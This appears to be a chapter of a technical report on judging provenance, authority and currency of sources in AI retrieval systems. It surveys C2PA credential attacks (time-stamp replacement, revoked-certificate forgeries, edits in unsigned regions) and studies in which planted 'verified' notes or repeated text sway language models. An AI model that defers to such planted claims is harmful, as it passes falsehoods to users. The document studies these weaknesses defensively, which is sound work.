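Retrieval systems mostly read text, to which the standard came late. C2PA's announcement of version 2.3 lists plain text among the new file types. Version 2.4, from April 2026, has three methods for text, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements all of them. (Encypher sells signing services and describes itself as the author of C2PA's text specification.)

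- For a web page, the publisher puts the manifest, or preferably a link to it, in the head of the page, the part of the code that browsers do not display.
- For source code, XML and similar formats, the publisher adds a marked block inside a comment or in the file's opening lines. The block contains the manifest or its address.
- For plain text, software converts the manifest into invisible characters and adds them at the end. They survive copying and pasting.

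The plain-text method uses variation selectors, characters that normally choose between two forms of the character before them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background note for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method uses valid characters in a way the Unicode standard does not allow. They concede that it is unlikely to harm searching or the display of text. The method does take up space, however. For example, a modest manifest of 10,000 bytes would become 10,000 invisible characters, which occupy about 39,000 bytes in the usual encoding.

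The way retrieval systems prepare text can break all three methods. Text extraction software generally discards a web page's head and comments, along with any manifest they contain, and cleaning software may delete invisible characters. Even if the manifest survives, the hard binding is a hash of the whole text, so a single 140-token passage cannot match it. The designer therefore has to validate the page when the crawler fetches it, before the text is split, and attach the result to each passage as metadata.

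There is little sign that anyone uses credentials on text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the adopters as camera makers, Adobe, image generators, and browsers and platforms that are adding verification. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) defines digital media as images, audio or video, which leaves out text. There seems to be no published count of publishers that sign their articles, and no public account of an AI search service that validates the text it retrieves. Credentials on text are technically possible, but a system that required them now would have almost nothing to check.

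### The April 2026 security analysis

The most thorough criticism of the standard is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one member at the US National Security Agency. The team carried out the first formal analysis of the standard's core protocols, modelling the exchanges between the parties mathematically and searching for ways to subvert them. They also tested the validators that people use.

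The C2PA standard is meant to guarantee that a validator can detect changes to the credentials and to the covered parts of the file. The team added three goals that they consider essential. The signer and the validator should agree on the time of signing, validators should agree with each other, and a validator should detect a change anywhere in the file. They concluded that the standard achieves none of these five goals.

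An attacker can replace the time stamp on a signed file without causing validators to display a warning, because nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp. Validators then show the new date. An honest time-stamping authority cannot have received a signature before it existed, so the new time stamp must be later than the signing. The specification also requires it to fall within the life of the certificate. The attack can therefore make an old file look more recent, which could mislead a system looking for current information.

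A case involving Nikon shows the fault with revocation. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a user of a photography forum, showed that Nikon's Z6 III would sign a picture that the camera had not taken. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that he used an ordinary camera function and did not have to break the camera's cryptography. Nikon suspended its photo authentication service, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that it decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. After the suspension, cameras that already had a certificate could still sign pictures. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera lost its certificate only when the photographer next connected it to Nikon's online service.

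Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation of Nikon's certificates to November 2025. Months later, they tested an AI-generated image with a Nikon signature on two validators that C2PA had certified as conforming. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid, Verifieddit reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. A retrieval system that relied on Inspect would have accepted the image, while one that relied on Verifieddit would have rejected it for no visible reason.

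Strict checking would not have closed the gap completely. Under the standard, a certificate must have been valid at the time of signing, so a forgery signed and time-stamped before the certificate was revoked may still pass.

The signature does not cover some parts of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's location unprotected so that users can remove it for privacy. The team put in a false location, and a conforming validator displayed it as though the phone had recorded it. Six months after version 2.4 appeared, Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, published a picture of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers of 28 August 2026 and a valid time stamp from some hours before the draw. He had edited the picture after it was time-stamped, in a region that the signature did not cover. None of the verification tools he could find flagged anything unusual.

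Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. This is a serious drawback for archives, whose whole purpose is to keep documents for longer than that, and there is not much public evidence that libraries or archives have adopted the standard. (The Arizona office also runs the state's library and archives, which makes its pilot the nearest example.)

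C2PA's certification scheme offers limited reassurance because it relies mostly on what companies report about their own products and does not inspect source code. Google's Pixel Camera app has the scheme's highest security rating. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) presents an AI-generated image that validates as an unedited photograph from that app. The weakness was in the phone, not the specification, but the credential looks the same wherever the weakness lies.

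Attacks on cameras matter less for text, which a publisher would normally sign on its own server, but revocation and expiry are still just as important because the server's key can leak and its certificate will expire.

### The case for the standard

C2PA does not seem to have answered the analysis point by point, but its documents contain replies to several of the criticisms, and its critics concede some points. *Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) defends the design as a combination of established standards already proven elsewhere. Golaszewski and colleagues accept this about the cryptography but object to how the specification combines the parts.

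C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. A validator that queries an issuer about a certificate reveals that somebody is looking at a file signed with it. The specification forbids the alternative, downloading the issuer's full list of revoked certificates, because the lists can be long and slow to fetch. The team considers this ban a mistake, since downloading the list reveals nothing about what the reader is viewing. A search system's crawler fetches millions of pages and has no private reading habits to protect, so its designer can turn the check on.

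The unprotected regions have a technical justification as well as the privacy one. A PNG image, for example, contains checksums that software must correct after it inserts the signature, so the signature cannot cover them. Buchanan at first wanted to abolish the unprotected regions, but he now recommends that the specification list exactly which regions each file format may leave unsigned, and that validators enforce the list.

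The specification has a fairly strong defence against the criticism that signatures stop validating when certificates expire. It allows a signature with a trusted time stamp to validate indefinitely, so the fault lies partly with signers who leave the time stamp out. But that does little to help someone who receives a file without one. An archive or search index can protect itself by validating each document on arrival and recording the result and the date, since that record will remain usable after the certificate expires.

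Later versions of the specification have fixed only some of the faults. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 in their full study, and in an abstract revised in June 2026 they wrote that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 had adopted some of their suggestions. They found that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.3, for example, lets a manifest include the version of the specification it follows, and lets a validation result include the version and trust list used. The team had blamed missing version numbers for some of the contradictions between validators, but both additions are optional. Time stamps can still be replaced, revocation checks are still optional, and some regions are still unprotected.

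A designer can reduce the damage by having the system read the validator's detailed output instead of its one-word verdict. Version 2.3 has separate codes for a skipped revocation check, an untrusted time stamp and unusual unprotected regions. The system could treat a credential with any of these codes as unverified. The team is more cautious and would not yet rely on the standard for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

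### Watermarks that disagree with credentials

A manifest accompanies the content, while a watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, in the pixels of a picture or the choice of words in a text. A watermark holds much less information but is more likely to survive a screenshot. *Content Credentials*, guidance from the NSA and its foreign partners, describes a combination called Durable Content Credentials, in which a watermark or a fingerprint can lead software to a stored copy of the manifest if the file has lost its own.

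An image's manifest and watermark can contradict each other even when both pass verification. For example, the manifest may record a camera as the image's origin while the watermark comes from an image generator. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes this problem. It reports that attackers can replace a manifest with one that makes different assertions, or craft content whose fingerprint matches someone else's so that it inherits a legitimate history. A system that checks only the manifest will not detect either attack.

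Such a conflict is useful information, and it would be a mistake to settle it by always favoring one side. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats the disagreement as a concrete reason for a reviewer to investigate. An automatic system can similarly withhold the file from the model or pass it on with both results attached.

Anthropic began adding watermarks to AI-generated text in 2026. Such a watermark shows that somebody used an AI model, perhaps only to correct their grammar in a second language, but not whether the text is accurate. A retrieval system that marked down every watermarked page would penalise honest writers for their choice of tool.

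### Unsigned metadata and the PROV model

Almost all the provenance data that a system meets today is unsigned.

| Data | Who controls it | What a reader can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Date printed on the page | The publisher | Nothing without outside evidence |
| "Last-Modified" header | The web server's software or operator | Nothing without outside evidence |
| HTTPS connection | The holder of the domain's certificate | That the text came from that domain when the crawler fetched it |
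| PROV record | Whoever writes it | Whether the record is consistent with itself |
| Content Credentials | The signer | Whose key signed, and that the covered content is unchanged |

A header is a line of data that a server sends with a page. The "Last-Modified" header should give the time of the page's last change, but a server may update it when someone changes a menu, or generate a new one for each visit. Dates that a collection assigns to its documents can be misleading in similar ways.

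HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, already uses certificates and signatures. A crawler that fetches the ETA page over HTTPS can check that it reached the government's domain and that nobody altered the page on the way. A credential therefore adds little to a page that comes straight from its publisher. However, HTTPS protects only the connection, so a saved page carries no proof of where it came from or whether it was altered. A credential would add most to syndicated articles, forwarded PDFs and other copies, but those are also the files most likely to have lost it.

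The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general model of provenance called PROV in 2013. Its three basic terms are entity (a thing such as a document or dataset), activity (something that uses or produces entities) and agent (a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity). A record links them with relations such as "was derived from" and "was attributed to". In the earlier unemployment example, a PROV record could show that the agency's article was derived from version 1 of the statistics office's release, and that version 2 was a revision of version 1. A system with that record could have explained the conflict between 4.1% and 4.4% without searching for an old snapshot.

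PROV is better than a typical C2PA manifest at describing how a claim came about, but it does not include signatures, and anyone can write a false record. C2PA lets organisations define their own assertions, so a statistics office could place a PROV record inside a signed manifest. The signature would show who vouched for the history, but a reader would still have to decide whether the signer was in a position to know it.

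### What a missing credential implies

A missing credential is weak evidence against a document if most honest documents also lack one. Suppose that 5% of honest pages and 1% of planted pages have valid credentials. These figures are invented, and the true share for text is probably far lower. The likelihood ratio in favor of a page being honest is 5 divided by 1, or 5, if it has a credential. If it doesn't, the ratio is 95 divided by 99, or about 0.96, so the missing credential is almost no evidence that the page was planted.

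If 90% of pages are honest, a page with a credential has a 97.8% chance of being honest. But only 4.6% of pages would have a credential. For the rest, the check would lower the chance only slightly, from 90% to 89.6%.

The ratio of 5 could also easily fall, because people who plant pages can sign them too. If 5% of planted pages had credentials, having them would not be evidence either way, and if 10% did, it would count slightly against a page. This is another reason to check who signed. A credential from a known court or ministry keeps its value as evidence however many fraudsters buy their own certificates, unless they obtain that institution's key.

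Honest documents lack credentials for many reasons. Signing is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the data. C2PA's *Security Considerations* acknowledges that the standard does not protect against someone removing a manifest completely. Some people also have good reason to avoid signing. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, discusses a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a film-maker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. A system that distrusted unsigned footage would disadvantage people like her.

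A missing signature can be strong evidence of forgery when the publisher is known to sign nearly everything and the document should have come directly from it. Suppose a news agency signs 98% of its articles, and only 0.1% of forgeries have a valid signature from the agency. For a page on the agency's own site, a missing signature has a likelihood ratio of 2 divided by 99.9, or 0.02, so the system should not use the page until it has checked further. If the article is a copy on another site, and 70% of genuine copies lose their credentials, the ratio is only about 0.7. A system therefore needs to know where it got the page before it can interpret a missing signature.

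### Language models and signed provenance

No published experiment appears to have tested how language models respond to signed provenance data about the documents they retrieve, so it is not yet known whether a model would give a valid credential too much weight, too little, or none. Perhaps the most likely error is to read "verified" as "true", an error that C2PA's critics also see in its publicity.

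A useful experiment would give a model the same misleading text in four versions: with no credential, with a valid credential from an unrelated signer, with a valid credential from the organization named as the text's author, and with only a sentence claiming that the page is verified. Anyone can type that sentence, so it should not affect how often the model changes its answer. As a precaution, designers can supply the validator's findings in a separate field that the page's text cannot imitate, without waiting for the results.

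## Judging whether a source has authority on the question

A signature or domain name can show who issued a page, but a system still has to judge whether that issuer has authority on the question. Duranti's 1995 article recognises only two grounds for treating a record as reliable: its form is complete, and the procedure that created it was controlled.

A record's form is complete when it has every element that the surrounding legal and social system requires for the record to have consequences. The most common elements are a date, which links the maker to the facts, and a signature, which makes someone responsible for the content. The procedure is the set of rules for making the record, which may specify who is competent to sign it, require several people to record the same fact, or require that the same report go to several recipients at once. The stricter the rules and the more settled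 the routine, the more reliable the record. Duranti compares two memos from a manager to an employee, one signed and routed through the records office, the other emailed directly. Both are originals, but the employee can act on the signed memo and should check the contents of the emailed one.

These grounds are hard to apply on the web for the same reasons as the InterPARES requirements, because a forger can copy the form and outsiders rarely see the procedure. Duranti also lists what the user of a record needs to know about how it was made, and this list is easier to turn into questions about a web source. The table applies the list to a manufacturer's page about a child's car seat.

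| Question about the source | The page on the seat's price | The page on the seat's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Does the issuer make such statements routinely, under set rules? | Yes, the shop charges customers from the same price list | Partly, since no test procedure governs advertising copy |
| Did it make this one soon after the facts? | Yes, a new price usually appears when it takes effect | Doubtful, since some faults come to light only after years of use |
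| Is it competent to make this statement? | Fully, because it sets the price | Its engineers know the design, but the regulator decides whether the seat meets the legal standard |
| Does it have a duty or a direct interest in being accurate? | Yes, a wrong price costs it sales or brings complaints | Mixed: the law may require accuracy, but reassurance sells seats |

A page's authority depends on the question. A regulator's page, for example, would be a good source on safety but a poor one on today's price.

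A source's authority can depend on which answer it gives. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of firms with safe seats call them safe, and so do 90% of firms with unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so the assurance is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose also that 30% of firms with a faulty buckle post a recall notice, but only 0.1% of firms with a sound one do. That ratio is 300, so the notice is strong evidence of a fault. The firm is equally competent in both cases, but it has no reason to invent a fault in its own product.

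### An objection to the criteria

MacNeil's *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* (2001) objects to all criteria of this kind. She traces them to seventeenth-century ideas about evidence, such as John Locke's advice to weigh testimony by the number, integrity and skill of the witnesses. The criteria rest on the idea that a record is a witness to an event that happened independently of it. Drawing on Jacques Derrida and Michel Foucault, MacNeil argues that this is one historical view of how records relate to the world, and that it favours the sources that fit it, for instance written records over oral ones. Her best example is the signature, which archivists usually treat as a guarantee of truth. She points out that it can equally serve to stop people from asking whether the signer told the truth.

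The objection matters in practice. If people living beside a factory complained of fumes that the environmental agency's monitors never recorded, a system that scored sources by official status would discard the residents' reports, because the agency has the forms, the procedures and the legal duty.

MacNeil answers much of her own objection. Nobody can live as though documents gave no access to reality, and a statement can be good enough to act on without being certain. Societies also want officials to account for what they do, which requires some standard for records. She would keep the standards but treat them as open to revision. For retrieval, her objection seems decisive against a fixed ranking of source types, but much weaker against asking Duranti's questions afresh each time. The residents are competent witnesses to what they smelt, and they reported it promptly, but that doesn't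 mean they know what caused it.

### Relevance and style

Language models do not reliably check whether a source has authority on a question. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on each side and extracted the passage closest to the question from each page. They then gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and had it choose an answer. A passage's win rate is the share of trials in which the model chose that passage's answer. Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and each pair was shown in both orders.

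The researchers tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. In all but GPT-4, a passage's win rate correlated strongly with its similarity in meaning to the question, but not with its readability. They then edited the passages and compared each edit with a harmless one that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either made no difference to the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence that only stated which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially.

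Wan and colleagues treat this as a gap between models and human readers, who do respond to references and tone. The models were not obviously wrong to ignore these features, because a fraudster can add references to a page in seconds. But relevance is no evidence of authority either, and the models had little else to go on. The passages came without web addresses or dates, and the prompt told the models to use only the text. The experiment therefore shows what older models relied on when the designer had removed the metadata, but not how they would have used it.

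### Government, newspapers and individuals

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) includes sources in a test of how models choose between conflicting facts. The researchers created 7,440 conflicting pairs from 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities by changing one attribute at a time, such as a birth date or a budget, to an equally plausible value. Because the entities are invented, nothing in a model's training favours either value. Each of 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) read the two versions as tables and chose between answers A and B.

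The measure of source preference is a difference between two probabilities:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a newspaper, it favours the agency by 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability from the second removes any bias towards a particular value. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, so that a tendency to choose the first table would not count as a preference for its source.

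All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Across models, government sources ranked first, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 placed both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers added that option, although the tables gave them very little basis for a choice.

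It is hard to tell whether this ranking reflects authority on the question. The researchers gave each agency a name suited to the subject, such as a civil registry for facts about a person. A civil registry is an excellent source for a date of birth but a weaker one for a profession, and the ranking averages over attributes like these. The comparison nearest to a direct test was between newspapers from the subject's own town and newspapers from elsewhere, and most models favoured the local paper only slightly.

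Schuster and colleagues do not recommend the ranking, and they argue that no ranking is correct independent of context. Interest groups can capture institutions, and marginalized people can be more credible than the official account. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, a subject on which the individual had more authority than the newspaper.

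A designer can't find out how a model treats sources by asking it. Researchers asked models which of two sources was more credible and compared the replies with the models' behaviour in 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but significantly stronger. In 38, the two preferences were opposite. Two years earlier, Wan and colleagues had similarly found that models' ratings of how convincing a passage was bore little relation to how often they sided with it over a conflicting passage.

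Repetition overturned the ranking altogether. The researchers set a government table against a social media user's table and then supported the user's version in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift from the original preference | Version that the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
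| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |

Almost all of the shift came from seeing the text twice, and very little from having a second supporter. (How much a second supporter should count depends on whether the two supporters are independent, which is a separate problem.) An instruction to consider credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

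The researchers therefore tried training. They used Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, and kept an unchanged copy as a "teacher". The "student" copy read prompts with a repeated table, and training pushed its answer probabilities towards those that the teacher gave without the repetition. Training minimised this quantity:

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

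D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The smaller term keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary prompts.

The researchers trained the student model with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users. They combined the training with a prompt about credibility. When a government table was set against an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government table fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of the original. When the other source was social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

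The training makes the model considerably more consistent, but it preserves whatever ranking the model already had, even if that ranking was bad. The researchers do not know whether the training works outside tables and two-way choices.

### Favourite websites

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers and let them search the live web. Because real search results differ in content as well as source, the study compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results. All 12 models favoured items from Walmart, but only two favoured those from Target, another general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

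These preferences could outweigh the request. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the model selected the worse item a median of 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it selected the worse item 2% of the time. Relabelling an item from a disfavoured site as coming from a favoured one, without changing its content, also made the model more likely to select it.

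Some of this preference may be sensible. The judge that counted the requirements had only titles and snippets, and a booking site could be better in ways that a snippet omits, such as how it handles refunds. But Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information reduced the preference, which suggests that models use a site's name to make up for missing information about the item. If so, a designer can reduce the preference by retrieving more of the page.

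*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the pages AI agents cite come from more popular domains than their search results as a whole. The ranking it uses, Tranco, measures popularity, although the paper describes the higher-ranked domains as more authoritative.

### The word "verified"

In all these experiments, the model had a named source or some content to judge. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested a claim of authority that had neither. They gave eight models trivia questions, each with two possible answers, in three versions: one with no note, one that began with the note "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by the correct answer, and one with the same note followed by the wrong answer. The models replied in a short sentence. Qwen3.5, for example, correctly answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus,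 but named Saturn when the note gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Wrong answers without a note | Flip rate with the misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Seven of the eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed its answers. The researchers could interpret only about 77% of its replies, so its figure is based on a smaller share of the questions, but they consider the exception real because the same prompt changed the answers of every other model. Its result shows that not every model is susceptible to the note.

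The note's wording had a large effect on Gemma 4's accuracy. The model gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time with a note that one source suggested it, 21% with a note that it was "strongly suggested", and 67% with a note citing a verified source.

The researchers also had the user assert the same wrong answers, as a self-described expert who was "pretty sure". GPT-5.4's wrong answers rose by 34.5 points with the source's note and fell by 3.1 with the user's claim. Grok 4.20's rose by 79.6 points with the note and 0.8 with the claim. OLMo 2 responded about equally to both. One likely reason is that developers now train models not to agree with whatever a user asserts, and this training doesn't carry over to sources.

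The comparison is not quite fair, since "pretty sure" is a hedge and "verified" is not. But the researchers repeated the comparison in three open-weight models, using one fixed sentence and changing only whether the speaker was described as a verified expert source or as the user, and still found a gap of 20 to 50 points.

### Removing the internal direction

Kumar and Chopra then looked for the two kinds of deference inside the open-weight models. As a model reads, it represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts with the misleading source note and subtracted the average for prompts without it. The result is a direction, roughly the way in which the note shifts the model's internal state. They computed a user direction in the same way. To remove a direction v, scaled to length one, from an activation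 h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the misleading source by 64 to 78 points. Removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11 points, which is surprising because the two directions are almost parallel. A developer who suppresses a model's deference to users therefore cannot assume that its deference to sources will also disappear.

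To test a possible remedy, they fitted a more general authority direction to notes, some with correct answers and some with wrong ones, and then removed it. This lowered Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers under the misleading note from 42.7% to 5.2%, but GPT-OSS's rate fell only from 59.9% to 44.0%, and Gemma 4's barely fell. Two standard tests of general ability showed no detectable loss, though the samples were small enough to miss a drop of 6 to 14 points.

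The experiment did not test whether the models could still learn from a correct source after the removal. This ability is crucial for a retrieval system, because a model that ignored every source would resist all misleading notes but also fail to use correct ones. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

The headline flip rates probably overstate the danger for retrieval, because a bare note in a prompt could pass for an assurance from the user or the designer, which a model has some reason to accept. When the researchers moved the claim into a block marked as a retrieved document, Qwen3.5's wrong answers fell from 84.9% to 41.0% and OLMo 3.1's from 82.7% to 64.0%. Those rates are still far too high, since anyone can write such a claim.

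### Why a text cannot vouch for itself

Gemma 4 answered 90% of the trivia questions correctly without a note, so on average the odds were 9 to 1 against the other answer. Switching to that answer would be reasonable only if the note's likelihood ratio were above 9.

A page's own claim to be verified is far too weak as evidence to justify a change of answer. Suppose that 10% of accurate pages describe their contents as verified, and that 15% of false pages do so in order to be believed. The claim is then only 0.67 times as likely on an accurate page as on a false one, so it counts slightly against the page. Suppose instead that the system designer's own staff check documents and attach a "verified" label, which ends up on 50% of true statements and 1% of false ones. That label is 50 times as likely on a true statement as on a false one, and would justify a change of answer. The wording could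 be identical in both cases, so a system has to record where the label came from.

MacNeil's remark about signatures also applies to the word "verified", which can lead readers to stop asking who checked the statement, against what, and when. If the text names a verifier, the system can look for the statement on that body's own site. Otherwise, the word is no evidence that the statement is reliable.

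Warning labels may work no better than reassuring ones. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, gave Claude Opus 5 a record with the wrong colour code for an item, then asked it to give the code or abstain. The model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the record had no label, and in 15 of 24 when the metadata marked it "unchecked". The label made the model abstain more often, but mainly when the record's code was right. This is a small study of one artificial task, and the rate for the unlabelled record fell to 7 in 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. In a separate run, the model could use a tool to look up the code in a reliable source. It did so in all 144 conversations and made no mistakes. That run differed in other ways too, but giving a model a way to check a claim looks more useful than labelling the claim as unchecked.

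### Telling the model about the source

A designer can also give the model information about a source that isn't on the page. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) collected 120 yes-or-no questions for *AuthorityBench*, each with ten web documents from a deliberate mix of prominent and obscure sites. Five models each scored the sites for authority from their web addresses alone, then answered from the documents with the highest scores. Qwen3-14B answered 58.3% of the questions correctly with all ten documents, 76.7% with only the one it scored as most authoritative, and 51.7% with only the most relevant one. All five models answered more accurately when documents were selected by authority than by relevance.

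The questions favoured the method because they came from subjects, such as medicine, in which obscure sites often spread plausible errors. In a separate test, the researchers compared models' judgements of 10,000 domains with PageRank, an algorithm that rates a page by the links it receives from important pages. They concede that PageRank can miss authority on a particular topic. A respected specialist blog may score below a news aggregator with much less expertise in the subject.

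Ge, Wu and colleagues worked with harder material in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). Their dataset, CONFACT, contains 611 claims for which GPT-4 judged that a Google search had returned both supporting and refuting pages. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. The researchers took background on the outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources for bias and factual accuracy, and used it at three stages. They dropped pages from outlets with poor ratings, added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score when ranking, or placed a description of the outlet beside each passage when the model wrote its answer.

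Accuracy is misleading here because 486 of the 611 claims are false, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. A majority vote among the passages scored almost exactly the same. The table therefore gives macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights true and false claims equally, for two of the three models when they answered directly.

| Use of the outlet's background | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
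|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Dropping outlets with poor ratings | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Adding credibility to the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describing the outlet beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Background on outlets helped most at the answering stage, but only slightly. Ge and colleagues report an improvement of ten points for Llama 3.1, but in their results its best score with background was 69.3, against 68.5 for the best method without it. Using background in ranking did harm, which they explain by saying that a credible outlet may have nothing relevant to the claim, so its passages displace more useful ones. Having a language model write descriptions of outlets missing from the website brought no clear benefit.

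Dropping poorly rated outlets made almost no difference, probably because Media Bias/Fact Check had rated only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable. This may also explain why selecting by authority did so much better in AuthorityBench, where many of the errors came from obscure sites. People did no better at spotting the unreliable outlets. CONFACT's annotators trusted 69.8% of the outlets that the website had flagged as unreliable.

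A rating describes an outlet's general record, but a careful newspaper can still be wrong about a football transfer. A background note could instead give the answers to Duranti's questions for the specific case. For the car seat, it might read: "The manufacturer sets this price. It also sells the seat and did not commission an independent safety test." None of these studies tested such notes, so it is unknown whether models would use them better than they use ratings.

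## Judging whether a source still applies

A ministry, a court or a medical society can have full authority on a question and still give an answer that no longer applies. To notice this, a system has to distinguish between several dates. The table lists these dates for the January 2026 edition of the Home Office's factsheet, which gives the ETA fee as £16.

| Date | In the factsheet's case |
|---|---|
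| When someone wrote the text | Probably November 2025, judging by the web address |
| When someone last revised it | January 2026 |
| When the crawler collected the copy | For example, 3 December 2026 |
| When the £16 fee took effect | 9 April 2025 |
| When the £16 fee ceased to apply | 8 April 2026 |
| The date that the question is about | December 2026 for a traveller applying now, July 2025 for one checking an old receipt |

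The answer £16 is right if the question's date falls within the period when the fee is valid. The first three dates, like InterPARES's date fields, describe the text and its copies, and they don't establish whether the fee is valid on the question's date.

### Why newer is not always better

For a question about the past, the newest document can be the wrong choice. Systems may choose it anyway because they usually have some date for a text but none for when its claims stopped being true. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, asked models questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. They supplied passages from the relevant Wikipedia page, using either a version from soon after the year in question or the latest version. On questions the models had answered incorrectly from memory, Llama 3 8B answered 73% correctly with the earlier page and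 63% with the latest. Mistral 7B scored 72% and 68%, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 78% and 77%. The latest page usually still contains the old answer, but it also contains later ones that can mislead a small model.

A new page can also contain outdated facts. Suppose a travel blogger publishes a guide to London in November 2026 and copies the £16 fee from an article written the year before, although that fee lapsed seven months before the guide appeared. Publishers can make an old page look new with even less effort. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, point out that most updates to web pages are minor, such as a corrected typo, yet they reset the "last updated" line.

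A publication date can affect how a model ranks a passage. Fang and colleagues had seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, sort 100 passages by relevance to a query. They then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models sort the list again. All seven moved passages with more recent dates up. The average date of the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places. A complete reversal of the list would have raised the average by 90 years, so the models still ranked mainly by relevance. The design probably exaggerates the effect a little, because the top ten start with the ten oldest dates and any passage that replaces one of them raises the average.

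Some designers build in a preference for recent text on purpose. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses this score by default:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age / half-life)

Similarity is closeness in meaning, and the half-life is 14 days. A page from today with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.65, higher than the 0.63 for a two-year-old page with a similarity of 0.9. This scoring may suit news, but it would work poorly for finding a statute.

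The system applies the formula only to questions that ask for recent information. For a question about an earlier date, it first removes every document written after that date. But this can remove good sources, since a history written in 2026 may be the best account of 2014. The filter would also have removed the Wikipedia pages that worked best for Özer and Yıldız, which came from the year after the one asked about.

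### Statements with no known end date

If a page gives no end date, a system can estimate the chance that a statement still holds from its age and from how often statements of that kind change:

probability still valid = exp(−rate × age)

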